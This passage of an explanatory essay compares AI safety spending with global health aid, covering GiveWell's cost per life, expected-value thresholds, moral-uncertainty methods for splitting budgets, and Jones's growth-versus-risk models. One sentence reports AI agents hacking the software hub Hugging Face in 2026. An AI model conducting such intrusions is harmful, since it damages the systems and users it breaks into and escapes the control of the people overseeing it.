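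Voters may also treat a likely rescue differently from a speculative one. Health workers can count the bed nets they hand out, and trials show that nets prevent deaths, but no one will ever be able to identify a person whom a safety grant saved. A voter might therefore require safety work to save ten times as many expected lives as aid before she considered the two equal. She would be departing from expected value, but not contradicting her support for aid.

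A government can make its aid and AI safety policies consistent by doing more on one or less on the other. If aid budgets show how much a country cares about strangers, Britain's aid cuts are a reason to expect it to do less on AI safety too.

### The value of a life and the price of saving one

A reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* objected that Jones values a life at $10 million, while charities recommended by GiveWell save one for about $5,000, roughly 2,000 times less. The reader concluded that the same money would save far more lives if spent on global health.

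The conclusion may be right, but it doesn't follow from those two numbers. The first is what Americans would pay to avert a death, and the second is what it costs to avert one through malaria programmes. Dividing them shows that if the American government valued a Nigerian child's life as much as an American's, malaria programmes would be worth 2,000 times what they cost. Comparing those programmes with AI safety would also require the cost of saving a life through safety work, which neither number gives.

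The thread's author agreed with the comment but thought Jones had a different purpose. Jones wants to persuade policymakers, so he uses their usual value for a life and counts only Americans over the next 20 years.

### What a life costs now

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* lists four programmes, with these average costs for grants from 2022 to 2024:

| Programme | Cost of delivery | Cost per life saved |
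|---|---|---|
| Vitamin A supplements | $2 per child per year | $3,500 |
| Malaria medicine | $7 per child treated | $4,000 |
| Cash incentives for vaccination | $146 per extra infant vaccinated | $4,500 |
| Mosquito nets | $6 per net | $5,500 |

On average, a net costs $6 and saving one life takes about 900 nets, or $5,500. It takes that many because most people who sleep under nets would have survived without them.

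The averages combine places with very different costs. In March 2024, GiveWell made two grants to the same malaria medicine programme, expecting to save a life for about $3,500 in Borno, Nigeria, and for $6,500 in Togo, where each course of medicine cost twice as much to deliver. GiveWell (2021) calls its estimates "often highly uncertain" and rounds them up to the nearest $500 because its models aren't precise enough to show smaller differences.

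The next donation to a charity may do less than the average one, which GiveWell illustrates with a hypothetical charity that has two areas to cover. The first needs $1 million and has the most malaria, so nets save 200 lives at $5,000 per life. The second needs $2 million and has less malaria, so nets save 250 lives at $8,000 per life. The average cost is about $6,700 per life, but if other donors have already paid for the first area, a new donor pays $8,000 per life.

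These four programmes also make up a shrinking part of GiveWell's work. According to GiveWell's *Metrics Report 2025*, they received 29% of the $427 million it directed that year, compared with about three-quarters the year before. GiveWell attributes the change to the charities' funding needs, not to a lower opinion of them. It expects its 2025 grants to save about 86,000 lives, but that estimate covers only grants whose main aim was to reduce deaths. The rest of the money paid for things such as iron supplements, research and raising incomes. Dividing the full $427 million by 86,000 is therefore a poor measure of the cost per life saved, even though it gives the familiar figure of about $5,000.

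### Why the price may triple

*The Economist* reported in August 2026 that the marginal cost of saving a child's life could rise in the coming years from about $5,000 to $15,000 or more. This would happen because a large increase in donations would pay for the cheapest measures, such as malaria nets, and leave later donors to fund more expensive ones, such as malaria vaccines.

Berger considers this good news, and the arithmetic supports his view. If the first $1 billion saves lives at $5,000 each and a second $1 billion saves them at $15,000 each, donors save about 267,000 people instead of 200,000, at an average cost of still only $7,500. There would also be many people left to help, since more than four million young children die each year in low- and middle-income countries. GiveWell calculates that about seven-eighths of those deaths would not happen if the children faced the death rates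 of rich countries.

Coefficient Giving brought money forward to 2026 partly because it expects saving lives to cost more once other funders arrive. GiveWell also expects its grants to become less cost-effective, perhaps quickly if its funding jumps. But a tripling in price would be a much bigger change than any so far. When GiveWell last lowered its funding bar, it could pay up to a third more for the same benefit. To pay three times today's maximum, it would have to lower the bar from 6 times its benchmark to 2 times.

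Whether that happens depends on a few companies' share prices. Berger told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that his figure of $40 billion a year follows Nan Ransohoff's model. She estimated $370 billion in new philanthropic assets, and the model assumes donors will spend 10% of them each year. Coefficient Giving warns that the money it anticipates may never arrive.

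### How much must safety spending achieve?

Let *B* be the sum to spend, *k* the cost of saving a life through aid, and *N* the number of people a catastrophe would kill. Aid saves *B*/*k* people. Safety spending that lowers the probability of the catastrophe by *r* saves *rN* people in expectation. The two are equal when

*r* = *B*/(*k* · *N*).

With $1 billion, a cost of $5,000 per life saved and a population of eight billion, *r* is 200,000 divided by eight billion, or 0.0025 percentage points. At $15,000 per life, it falls to about 0.0008 percentage points. To match aid at $5,000 per life, safety spending has to remove 1/4,000 of the risk of extinction from AI if that risk is 10%, or 1/40 of it if the risk is 0.1%.

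The answer also changes with what the funder counts. These are the cuts in risk, in percentage points, that $1 billion of safety spending would have to achieve:

| What counts | Aid at $5,000 per life | Aid at $15,000 per life |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction, living people only | 0.0025 | 0.0008 |
| A catastrophe that kills 5 billion | 0.004 | 0.0013 |
| A catastrophe that kills 2 billion | 0.01 | 0.0033 |
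| Extinction, counting years of life | 0.0038 | 0.0013 |
| Extinction, plus one future generation of 8 billion | 0.0013 | 0.0004 |
| Extinction, plus 10^14 future people | 0.0000002 | 0.00000007 |

Counting years of life favours aid somewhat, because the people it saves are mostly small children. The table uses 60 years of life gained for each child saved and 40 years remaining for the average person alive today. A funder could instead start from $100 for a year of healthy life, the most that Coefficient Giving will now pay. At that price, $1 billion buys 10 million years, and the same sum spent on AI safety would have to cut the risk by 0.0031 percentage points to match it.

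The last two rows leave out any effect that aid has on the size of later generations. They also assume that the future people would be born if AI didn't wipe humanity out, though something else might do so first. *What is the Expected Value of Working on AI Safety?* (Hazem, 2026) includes a calculator for people considering safety careers. It discounts each future generation by the chance that nuclear war, a pandemic or another non-AI cause wipes humanity out before that generation is born. Hazem cites an estimate that the risk from natural causes is below 1 in 14,000 a year. If the risk from everything except AI were 1 in 14,000 a year, humanity could expect to last about 14,000 more years, with about 1.4 trillion births at 100 million a year. Safety spending would then match aid at $5,000 if it cut AI risk by about 0.00001 percentage points. Human-made dangers would shorten that future,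 so safety spending would have to cut AI risk by more to match aid.

The difference between the two price columns favors safety less than it appears to. The same AI fortunes that could triple the cost of saving a life through aid would also greatly increase spending on safety. If returns to safety spending are logarithmic, tripling it makes the next dollar a third as useful, which exactly cancels the advantage safety gains when the price of aid triples. Philanthropic commitments to AI safety are already set to triple between 2025 and 2026.

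### Do lives saved today make the future larger?

Counting future people seems to settle the comparison in favor of AI safety, unless saving a child today also adds people to later generations. *Is Existential Risk Mitigation Uniquely Cost-Effective?* (Alexandrie and Eden, 2023) uses standard models of population change to challenge the idea that preventing extinction should be the top priority for anyone who weighs present and future people equally.

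*Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective?*, a forum post about a paper by the same authors, uses two quantities. *U* is the number of current lives that remain after an event, divided by the number there would be without it. *W* is the same fraction for current and future lives together. If a catastrophe kills a quarter of the people alive, *U* is 0.75. If every later generation is also a quarter smaller than it would have been, *W* is 0.75 too. Extinction in the near future would reduce both to zero.

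Now suppose that policymakers care only about current lives and have a fixed budget for reducing risks. Spending on each risk lowers its probability, with diminishing returns. If they spend something on every risk and divide the budget as well as they can, the last dollar saves the same expected number of current lives wherever it goes. To a longtermist, the next dollar for a given risk is then worth that common amount multiplied by

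(1 − *W*)/(1 − *U*),

which is the share of all lives that the event destroys divided by the share of current lives:

| Event | Current lives lost | All lives lost | Relative value of the next dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 100% | 100% | 1 |
| A quarter of people die, and later generations stay a quarter smaller | 25% | 25% | 1 |
| A quarter die, and the population soon recovers | 25% | close to 0% | close to 0 |
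| A quarter die, and later generations are half as large | 25% | 50% | 2 |

A longtermist has reason to spend the next dollar on preventing extinction rather than smaller catastrophes only if populations recover from the smaller ones. If the losses are permanent and a smaller catastrophe also does lasting damage beyond the deaths, she should prefer to spend on preventing the smaller catastrophe.

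The same reasoning applies to malaria. $1 billion of aid saves 200,000 people, or 0.0025% of everyone alive. Suppose they have as many descendants as anybody else, so every later generation is 0.0025% larger. Then aid and safety still break even at a risk reduction of 0.0025 percentage points, whether the future holds ten billion people or 10^24, because each future person adds to the value of both in the same proportion. AI safety would lose the 4,000-fold lead over bed nets that it has under Greaves and MacAskill's smallest population estimate.

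That requires the effect to last, but there are good reasons to think it would fade. Parents who lose a child may have another. A population's size may depend more on land, housing and people's choices about family size than on how many ancestors it had. The effect might last for several generations, but the number of people living around other stars in a million years seems very unlikely to depend on how many children survived malaria in 2026. If only a thousandth of the effect lasted and the future were very large, safety spending would match aid if it cut the risk by 0.0000025 percentage points.

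The policymakers in these models are also idealised. Few real governments have divided their budgets so that a dollar for preventing pandemics saves as many people as a dollar for AI safety. Where governments have neglected a risk, the next dollar spent on reducing it may do more good than a dollar spent elsewhere, even by the standards of people who care only about those alive today.

### What evidence is there on risk reduction per dollar?

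The figure that would decide the comparison for living people is a guess in every model. With each set of assumptions applied to all eight billion people alive, $1 billion of safety spending does the following:

| Assumption | Cut in extinction risk (percentage points) | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's baseline, with a 1% risk | 0.00001 | $1.1 million |
| Greaves and MacAskill's guess, with a 0.1% risk | 0.001 | $12,500 |
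| Greaves and MacAskill's guess, with a 1% risk | 0.01 | $1,250 |

At $5,000 per life saved, aid is more cost-effective than AI safety in the first two cases and less cost-effective in the third. At $15,000 per life, aid is also less cost-effective in the second case. On Jones's baseline, aid would still be more than 70 times as cost-effective as AI safety.

Hazem's calculator shows how fragile such estimates are. He set one of its inputs at 30%, which he calls a judgement call. He had found that applications to MATS, a training programme for safety researchers, were growing 1.8-fold a year, while the number of working researchers was growing only 1.25-fold. But he found no measurements of the input itself and was unsure whether anyone could measure it.

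Hazem made a more ordinary but more damaging mistake when he attributed a 0.75% probability of AI catastrophe to Samotsvety, a group of forecasters. A member pointed out that the group's 2022 estimate was 25%, about 33 times higher. That correction alone makes safety work about 33 times as valuable in any model that multiplies the probability of catastrophe by the share of it that safety work prevents. Hazem, who had used an AI model to find sources, wrote that other numbers were probably wrong too. He now endorses the post only as an illustration of what sceptical assumptions imply.

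Large funders have mostly relied on a looser argument. Berger told Smith that Coefficient Giving took up AI safety, which seemed strange at the time, because it was "a low probability, but a really big outcome". He thinks those early bets have "aged really well". One of them was Redwood Research, which received $36 million from Coefficient Giving in November 2025. After AI agents hacked the software hub Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood to help analyse the breach.

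The company involved wanted Redwood's help, which is some evidence that the grant paid for useful expertise but much weaker evidence that it reduced extinction risk. At $5,000 per life, $36 million would save 7,200 people. To do as much for people alive today, Redwood's work would have to cut extinction risk by about 1 in 1.1 million. An analysis of one hack could plausibly do that if it changed how companies contain their most capable models, but it could achieve nothing if they ignored it.

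## How can a funder who is unsure of the right priorities divide a budget?

Being unsure which goal matters most doesn't by itself justify funding both. Suppose a funder with $100 million thinks there is a 60% chance that the right moral view puts people alive today first, and a 40% chance that it puts the long-run future first. The most popular method among philosophers who study moral uncertainty could give the whole budget to AI safety, and a simpler method would give it all to welfare, rather than splitting it 60/40 to match those probabilities.

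To compare the methods, suppose that on the welfare view, each million spent on welfare is worth 1 unit of moral value and safety spending is worth nothing. On the long-run view, the stakes are 1,000 times larger, so each million spent on safety is worth 1,000 units and welfare spending is worth nothing. Suppose also that returns are constant.

### Adding up value across moral views

Philosophers call the strength of the moral reasons for an option its choiceworthiness. To maximise expected choiceworthiness, the funder multiplies the value of an option on each view by her credence in that view, and adds up the results. If *h* is her welfare spending in millions, the total is

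0.6 · *h* + 0.4 · 1,000 · (100 − *h*) = 40,000 − 399.4*h*,

which is highest when *h* is zero. She would switch to welfare only if her credence in the long-run view fell below about 0.1%, and then she would move the whole budget at once.

Smaller stakes don't lead to a split budget either. In *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, Lloyd describes a donor who has the same 60/40 credences, but now each view's favoured cause does only five times as much good per dollar as the other. If she gives *h*% of her money to global health, the expected total is 260 + 0.8*h*, so she should give everything to global health.

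A simpler method is to act on whichever view has the most credence, which also sends the whole $100 million to welfare. But if the funder notices that her welfare view is really two views with 30% credence each, the long-run view now has the most credence and all the money goes to safety, even though she hasn't changed her mind about anything.

Expected choiceworthiness avoids that problem, and it also finds good compromises. Lloyd gives a case with three options and two moral views, held with credences of 51% and 49%. Option A is worth 10 on the likelier view and −10 on the other, option C is the reverse, and option B is worth 9 on both. Someone who acts only on the likelier view picks A and takes a 49% risk of doing something terrible. Expected choiceworthiness favours B, which has an expected value of 9, compared with 0.2 for A and −0.2 for C. Supporters add that expected value is the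 standard way to handle uncertainty about facts, and they see no reason to treat moral uncertainty differently.

Comparing the options by expected value requires a common scale across moral views. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) point out in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* that dollars measure every outcome at a casino, but rival moral views have no obvious common unit. Suppose a funder gives the welfare view a probability of 0.6 and the long-run view 0.4, and a dollar for nets does 1,000 times as much good as a dollar for safety on the welfare view, but a thousandth as much on the long-run view. If she fixes the value of a dollar for nets at 1 on both views, a dollar for safety is worth about 0.4 × 1,000 = 400, so safety has the higher expected value. If she instead fixes the value of a dollar for safety at 1, a dollar for nets is worth about 0.6 × 1,000 = 600, so nets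 have the higher expected value.

Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) encountered the same reversal in 2018 when it compared chickens with people. One way to avoid it is to rescale each view so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same on both. In the 60/40 example, this removes the factor of 1,000 and gives the whole budget to welfare. The same method with the same credences can therefore give opposite answers, depending on how the funder sets the scale.

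### Splitting by credence

Kaczmarek and colleagues call the 60/40 answer "Proportionality". Under this rule, a funder with 60% credence in a view spends 60% of the money according to that view. The funder needs no common scale for comparing views, and enormous stakes under one view cannot determine the whole budget, as they can when fanaticism goes unchecked. Many people find the rule intuitive, and Kaczmarek and colleagues think some large philanthropists already use something like it.

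The intuition that donors should split their donations may be a bias, though. When a pension provider offers four bond funds and one stock fund, many investors put four-fifths of their savings into bonds. When it offers four stock funds and one bond fund, similar people put four-fifths into stocks. Lloyd concedes that the intuition about donations could be a similar mistake. He replies that moral uncertainty differs from uncertainty about facts, and that his own intuition about moral cases holds up much better on reflection, though this second reply won't persuade anyone who lacks that intuition.

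Splitting can also waste money. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine a donor who is torn equally between a view on which new happy people make the world better and a view on which having children is wrong. If she gives half her money to a fertility programme and half to contraception, the two cancel out. Both views rank bed nets above doing nothing, so giving everything to nets would be better than the split on either view. A strict split misses this option because it spends each half on one view's first choice, regardless of where the other half goes.

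AI safety and welfare don't cancel out so neatly, but a fixed split can still forgo gains from trade. Open Philanthropy suggested a deal in which long-run causes get more money if the risk of civilisational collapse turns out high, and near-term causes get more if it turns out low. Suppose that the two cases are equally likely, and that on the long-run view a safety dollar is worth three times as much when the risk is high. The funder starts from 60/40 and agrees to move $20 million to safety if the risk is high, or $30 million to welfare if it is low:

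| | Welfare / safety ($ million) | Change on the welfare view | Change on the long-run view |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 40 / 60 | −20 | +60 |
| Low risk | 90 / 10 | +30 | −30 |
| Average | 65 / 35 | +5 | +15 |

The deal is better in expectation on each view, though it turns out better in only one of the two cases. The funder has to make it before she learns which case is real, because after that, keeping it would always be worse on one of the views.

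### Parliaments and bargaining

Bostrom and others have proposed that a person with moral doubts imagine a parliament in which each moral view has delegates. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024) try to make this idea precise in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. If the funder allocates seats by credence and puts the budget to a simple majority vote, the 60 welfare delegates outvote the 40 long-run delegates and take all $100 million. The delegates therefore need something to bargain with. In the version that the Happier Lives Institute's *Wheeling and dealing* explores, each view's delegates receive a share of the money in proportion to credence and then negotiate.

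The more formal version, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, set out in an earlier draft, uses a formula from the mathematician John Nash. The funder picks the split that maximises

(*u*₁ − *d*₁)^0.6 · (*u*₂ − *d*₂)^0.4

among the splits that leave neither side worse off than it would be without a deal. Here *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the values of the split on the welfare view and the long-run view, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the values if the talks fail, and the exponents are her credences. Multiplying every value on the long-run view by 1,000 multiplies the whole expression by the same constant, so the larger stakes make no difference.

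What happens without a deal matters a great deal. With constant returns, the formula gives welfare whatever it would receive if the talks failed, plus 60% of any money that failure would waste:

| If the talks fail | Welfare / safety ($ million) |
|---|---|
| Nobody spends anything | 60 / 40 |
| A lottery gives welfare a 60% chance of the whole budget, and safety a 40% chance | 60 / 40 |
| Welfare gets $50 million and the rest is lost | 80 / 20 |
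| Safety gets $50 million and the rest is lost | 30 / 70 |
| Welfare gets everything | 100 / 0 |

The delegates are imaginary, so nobody can check which row is right. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing the starting point that gives satisfactory results, but a funder who already knows which result would satisfy her has little need for the bargain.

A risk-averse delegate also gets a smaller share from bargaining. Lloyd supposes that the value of health spending rises with its square root, so the health delegate values a guaranteed $36 million as much as a 60% chance of $100 million. If the alternative to a deal is the lottery, the delegate would accept anything above $36 million. Nash's formula then gives health about $50 million, although the funder's credence in the health view is still 60%.

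Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also point out that, with constant returns, the method treats a guaranteed 60/40 split as no better than a lottery with a 60% chance of giving everything to welfare. They doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to let a weighted coin decide where all the money goes.

The method's answer can also depend on how the funder groups her decisions. In one example, Jenny must decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give $1 million to homeless people or to work against extinction. She is torn equally between utilitarianism, under which the donation matters more, and common-sense morality, under which the killing matters more. If she bargains over the choices separately, she should toss a coin for each. If she bargains over them together, she should follow common-sense morality on the killing and utilitarianism on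 the donation, so she refuses to kill and gives the money to prevent extinction. A foundation would face the same difficulty in deciding whether to bargain over one year's grants or ten years'.

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a version of expected choiceworthiness that doesn't need a shared scale from the start. In the published version, they called it "an open question" which approach was better.

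### How Coefficient Giving does it

In *Worldview Diversification* (2016), Karnofsky set out an approach for Open Philanthropy, which he then led. Under worldview diversification, a funder puts substantial money behind every worldview it finds highly plausible, without necessarily giving each an equal share. Karnofsky uses "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours one kind of giving.

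Karnofsky's argument from expected value depends on strongly diminishing returns. He guessed that, past a certain point, ten times as much money for a cause might do only twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, and a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good in the best one and 1 unit in each of the others. Putting everything into the best does 10 units of good, while spreading the money evenly does 5 + 9 = 14. But if the best were 1,000 times as good as the others, concentrating the money would do 2,000 units and spreading it only 1,009. Karnofsky accepted that the argument works only for worldviews of broadly similar expected value, so it does not apply to the 60/40 example.

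Another of his arguments could still hold with the larger stakes. People with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich might agree that whoever ends up with far more money than the rest will give some of it to everyone's favourite causes. By his figures, the rich person loses at most half of what she could have achieved for her own cause, and the others gain far more than they could have achieved alone. Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree beforehand to share any winnings. But a real donor is already rich and never made such an agreement.

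In 2018 Open Philanthropy expected to recommend that at least half its money go to improving the long-run future and about 10% to "straightforward charity", which in practice meant GiveWell's recommendations. If its other rules left less than 10% for straightforward charity, it would make up the difference. Some of its board members worried that without such giving, they could more easily deceive themselves about their ambitious projects.

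Coefficient Giving's current method is looser. *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews: global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risk, scientific and technological progress, and one that includes animals. Coefficient Giving generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview, and says it has no precise formula. It now argues mainly that no common scale can rank the worldviews, because they differ on what kind of thing matters. It accepts that it will therefore fail to do the most good by any single standard.

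The boundaries between worldviews are partly arbitrary. In 2018 Open Philanthropy considered four, combining a long-run or near-term focus with a concern for humans alone or for animals too. If the four split $100 million equally, long-run causes would get $50 million. But the two long-run worldviews recommended almost the same grants, so Open Philanthropy thought it could treat them as one. With three worldviews, an equal split would give long-run causes only $33 million. A funder can avoid this by splitting the budget according to her credence in each worldview, but only if she can put numbers on those credences. Outsiders can't infer her credences from the budget, even in a year when AI safety and GiveWell each get about $1 billion.

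### Uncertainty about facts is a different reason to diversify

Karnofsky's definition of a worldview combines moral uncertainty with uncertainty about facts and methods, but the two call for different responses. A funder might be certain that every life counts equally but unsure whether safety grants work. If each extra dollar does as much good as the last, she should still give her whole budget to the cause with the higher expected value, despite that doubt. Investors spread their money to avoid ruin, but Coefficient Giving notes that philanthropists have no equivalent of going bankrupt.

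The chance to learn is a better reason to fund both. Suppose each million spent on nets does 1 unit of good, while each million spent on safety does either 3 units or none, with equal probability. Putting the whole $100 million into safety does 150 units on average. If the first $10 million of safety grants showed which case was true, the funder could continue if they worked and switch to nets if they didn't. Her average would then be (300 + 90)/2 = 195. She won't learn that much about extinction from any grant, but she could learn whether a research group produces methods that AI companies use.

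Diminishing returns can justify funding both causes even if the funder is certain of the right priorities. But in the 60/40 example, assuming logarithmic returns, a funder who maximizes expected choiceworthiness would still give welfare only about $150,000.

Asking a funder what would change her split helps explain why she chose it. If a new study of malaria or AI would change it, at least part of her uncertainty is about facts. If more money entering a field would change it, she is responding to diminishing returns. If neither would change it, the split probably reflects doubt about values, or a wish to treat people who hold different values fairly.

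### How donors should respond to one another

Karnofsky did not think that someone giving $100,000 a year should diversify, since she is too small to change the returns in any field.

Two large donors have to account for each other's giving. Suppose that each has $100 million and returns are logarithmic. Ann wants 80% of their combined money to go to safety, and Beth wants 50%. If Beth splits her own money evenly, Ann gives everything to safety, and the total is $150 million for safety and $50 million for welfare. To get the even division she wants, Beth has to give her whole $100 million to welfare, and someone who saw only her budget would think she cared about nothing else.

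Expected donations from new AI wealth may also affect when a funder should give. In December 2025 Jeff Kaufman, who directs the biosecurity group SecureBio Detection, argued that a donor's dollars are worth more now if a great deal of money will reach the charities they care about next year. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes the debate that followed. Transformer is funded mainly by Coefficient Giving.

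With logarithmic returns, if a field receives $100 million this year and $400 million next year, a dollar now is worth four times as much as a dollar then. If there is only a 50% chance of the increase, and funding otherwise stays at $100 million, a dollar now is worth 1.6 times as much. That is still a good reason to give early, but waiting a year is better if it would help the donor find a charity twice as good.

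The money may also never come. Transformer mentions that Anthropic's value could collapse, or that its employees could buy superyachts instead of donating. Charities remember FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder promised large grants before it failed in 2022. Kaufman thinks charities are less likely to have to return gifts this time, because the donated shares would be legitimately earned.

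A small donor who gives to health because they expect new money to fill AI safety would be making a mistake if that money instead went to health, which Anthropic's president has described as a growing focus. The effect of new money also depends on how quickly returns fall. Karnofsky saw little sign of diminishing returns in cash transfers to the global poor, and Coefficient Giving says the expected new philanthropy remains small compared with the problems it could help solve. A large amount of new money would therefore probably reduce the value of the next dollar more in AI safety, a much smaller field, than in cash transfers.

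Even within AI safety, the new donors may leave gaps. Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, has said its employees could become major donors to the kind of nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. Under Anthropic's policy, such reviewers should have no financial interest in the company. Critics also expect Anthropic's staff to avoid funding groups that want to stop or slow AI development, such as PauseAI. A donor without AI shares could do an unusual amount of good by funding independent reviewers, or critics whose work she thinks is sound, even if the field overall has plenty of money.

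Large funders' budgeting rules affect what a small donation achieves. If Coefficient Giving would otherwise have filled a malaria charity's funding gap, a $10,000 donation to the charity frees $10,000 for Coefficient Giving to use elsewhere. That money will probably stay in global health if Coefficient Giving keeps a separate budget for each worldview, but with a single budget it could go to AI safety, and the donor would in effect have funded research she didn't choose.

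Money from AI investments can also go to the worst-off. In October 2026, Coefficient Giving announced that it would donate any shares it receives from its impact investments in AI and biosecurity companies to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets that protect children from malaria. It did this to avoid having a financial interest in those companies.

### Can governments use these methods?

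A foundation may act on its owner's moral credences, but a finance minister has no right to act on hers. She could instead weight each view by the share of citizens who hold it. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would then let a small minority take the whole budget. If 10% of citizens held the long-run view with its 1,000-fold stakes, safety would score 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 per million and welfare 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Everyone would also have a reason to exaggerate the stakes.

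Splitting a budget by population share protects minorities from getting nothing, but it would also pay for projects that most citizens think worthless or harmful. And although a legislature can give 40% of a research budget to AI safety, many government decisions can't be split, such as whether to ban training a dangerous model. Kaczmarek and colleagues make the same point about private choices, arguing that proportionality doesn't help someone decide whether to push a man in front of a runaway trolley.

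Bargaining fits public budgets better because legislators actually bargain, and the law often determines what happens if they fail to agree. In some countries, last year's budget continues. Suppose legislators gave $95 million to welfare and $5 million to safety last year, and have $120 million to divide this year. If the extra $20 million would go unspent without a deal, Nash's formula with 60/40 weights divides only that sum, so welfare gets $107 million and safety gets $13 million. Splitting the whole budget 60/40 would have given them $72 million and $48 million. The starting point is no longer arbitrary, but it strongly favours whatever the government already funds, which is rarely AI safety.

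Karnofsky imagines an agreement among people who don't know which of them will be rich. Citizens who don't know whether their party will win the next election might similarly agree that the winners should fund some of the losers' priorities. But Karnofsky offered the idea as a rough principle for philanthropists, and it doesn't specify how large the share should be. Citizens also never gave the government their money on the condition that it would hedge between moral theories. A minister could more easily justify AI safety spending by its benefits to people alive today, as Shulman and Thornley propose.

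## When does spending on one goal help or hinder the other?

A bed net helps a child whether or not AI causes a catastrophe twenty years later, so AI safety work doesn't affect the net's value, though the two compete for money. A land reform meant to last for centuries would lose most of its value in such a catastrophe, so it is worth more if AI is made safer.

### Two ways to add up the value

Let *b* be spending on broad welfare benefits, *x* spending on AI safety, δ(*x*) the chance of a catastrophe and *V* the value of the future without one. If the welfare gains come before any catastrophe, the total value is

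*U*(*b*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) · *V*.

Jones's model of a society's safety budget has this same structure, with ordinary consumption in place of welfare. At the best split, the last dollar again does as much good spent on safety as on welfare. Saving more children this year doesn't change how useful safety research is.

If the gains last only when the world avoids catastrophe, the total is instead

(1 − δ(*x*)) · *V*(*b*).

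Moving a dollar from welfare to safety now adds −δ′(*x*) · *V*(*b*) and loses (1 − δ(*x*)) · *V*′(*b*). Setting the two equal and dividing by the total gives

−δ′(*x*)/(1 − δ(*x*)) = *V*′(*b*)/*V*(*b*).

The left side is the percentage by which the last dollar raises the chance of survival, and the right side is the percentage by which it raises the value of a surviving world. Here, progress on each goal makes progress on the other more valuable. For example, a reform that raises the value of a surviving world from 100 to 110 adds 9.8 in expectation when the risk is 2%, but only 5 when the risk is 50%.

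Suppose the risk is 2% and a surviving world is worth 100, so the expected value is 98. Removing the risk entirely would raise it to 100, an increase of 2/98, or about 2.04%. A reform that made the surviving world 3% better would raise it further, to 0.98 × 103 = 100.94. MacAskill and Assadi's argument against maxipok relies on the same comparison. If the risk were 10%, the reform would have to make the surviving world more than 11% better to be worth more than removing the risk.

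### Few welfare gains are known to last

The 2.04% applies to the whole future, and ordinary aid is very unlikely to reach it. A health programme that made everyone's life 1% better this year, with an effect that shrank by 2% a year, would add the equivalent of half a year of value over all time. If the future lasts a million years, that is an improvement of 0.00005%. A funder who looks only a century ahead would count it as about 0.4%, still only a fifth of what she would gain by removing the 2% risk.

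Researchers rarely follow aid recipients for long enough to learn how quickly the effects fade. One of the longest studies, by Hamory and colleagues (2021), found that Kenyans who had received extra years of deworming treatment as children spent about 14% more than others some twenty years later. That is an impressive gain from a cheap pill, but it doesn't show whether their great-grandchildren will be better off.

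So the additive model suits most aid better. A funder who switches to the multiplicative model should be able to explain why the benefit would persist, for example because the aid changes who owns land or who can vote.

### How much risk is faster growth worth?

AI could greatly improve people's welfare. If safety work slows AI development, poor people may wait longer for better medicine and higher incomes.

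Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, which a journal published the following year, asks how much extinction risk a society should accept in return for growth of 10% a year. In his first model, each year of running the AI raises consumption by 10% and carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He values a year of American life at $250,000, or six times average consumption. Another year of AI is worthwhile as long as that multiple is below

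growth/risk = 10%/1% = 10.

The multiple rises as people get richer, so the society should eventually stop running the AI. When it should stop depends on γ, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), it should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a 33% chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in living standards. At γ = 2, it should stop after 4.5 years, after accepting a 4% total risk of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, the ratio drops to 5, below today's multiple of 6, and the society should never start. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up".

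His second model has a single gamble at the start. If it succeeds, growth is 10% a year forever instead of 2%. These are the highest risks of extinction worth accepting:

| How fast consumption loses value | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

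In later slides, Jones summarises the results for γ = 2 and γ = 3 as "2% or less", which fits only γ = 3. The acceptable risk drops because, as in Growiec and Prettner's model, people who already have plenty gain little from more. Extra years of life don't lose their value in this way, so a halved death rate makes a much larger gamble acceptable. But halving the death rate is a strong assumption, since it means a life expectancy of 200 years.

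Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. If AI makes consumption infinite immediately but doesn't reduce deaths, discounting the future much less lowers the acceptable risk at γ = 2 from 7.1% to 3.1%. If AI also reduces deaths, discounting less raises it from 30% to 91%, mostly because longer lives make every later generation larger.

Nobody in either model can spend money to lower the risk. A society could therefore use Jones's thresholds to decide whether to take a gamble whose risk it cannot lower, but a funder of AI safety is trying to lower that risk. Jones says that waiting until the risk can be lowered might be best.

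### What a pause costs

*'The AI Dilemma'* (Houlden, 2024), a forum post, extends Jones's first model by assuming that the economy grows by 2% a year even without AI. This weakens the case for taking risks. In one case, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

Second, society can pause before it deploys the AI. Houlden assumes that a six-month pause lowers the annual risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, and that AI then brings 30% growth. In most of his cases the pause does more harm than good, because people get the growth later. But the best case raises the value of the future by 3.27%, while the losses are around 0.4%, so a planner should pause even if they think the best case is only a seventh as likely as a typical loss.

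He also calculated the best length of pause, assuming each year of waiting cuts the annual risk by 10% or 20%. At 10%, a five-year pause lowers the annual risk from 1% to about 0.6%, and a 13-year pause lowers it to 0.27%. In his table, a pause was best only if safety improved quickly and either consumption kept most of its value or the planner discounted the future very little.

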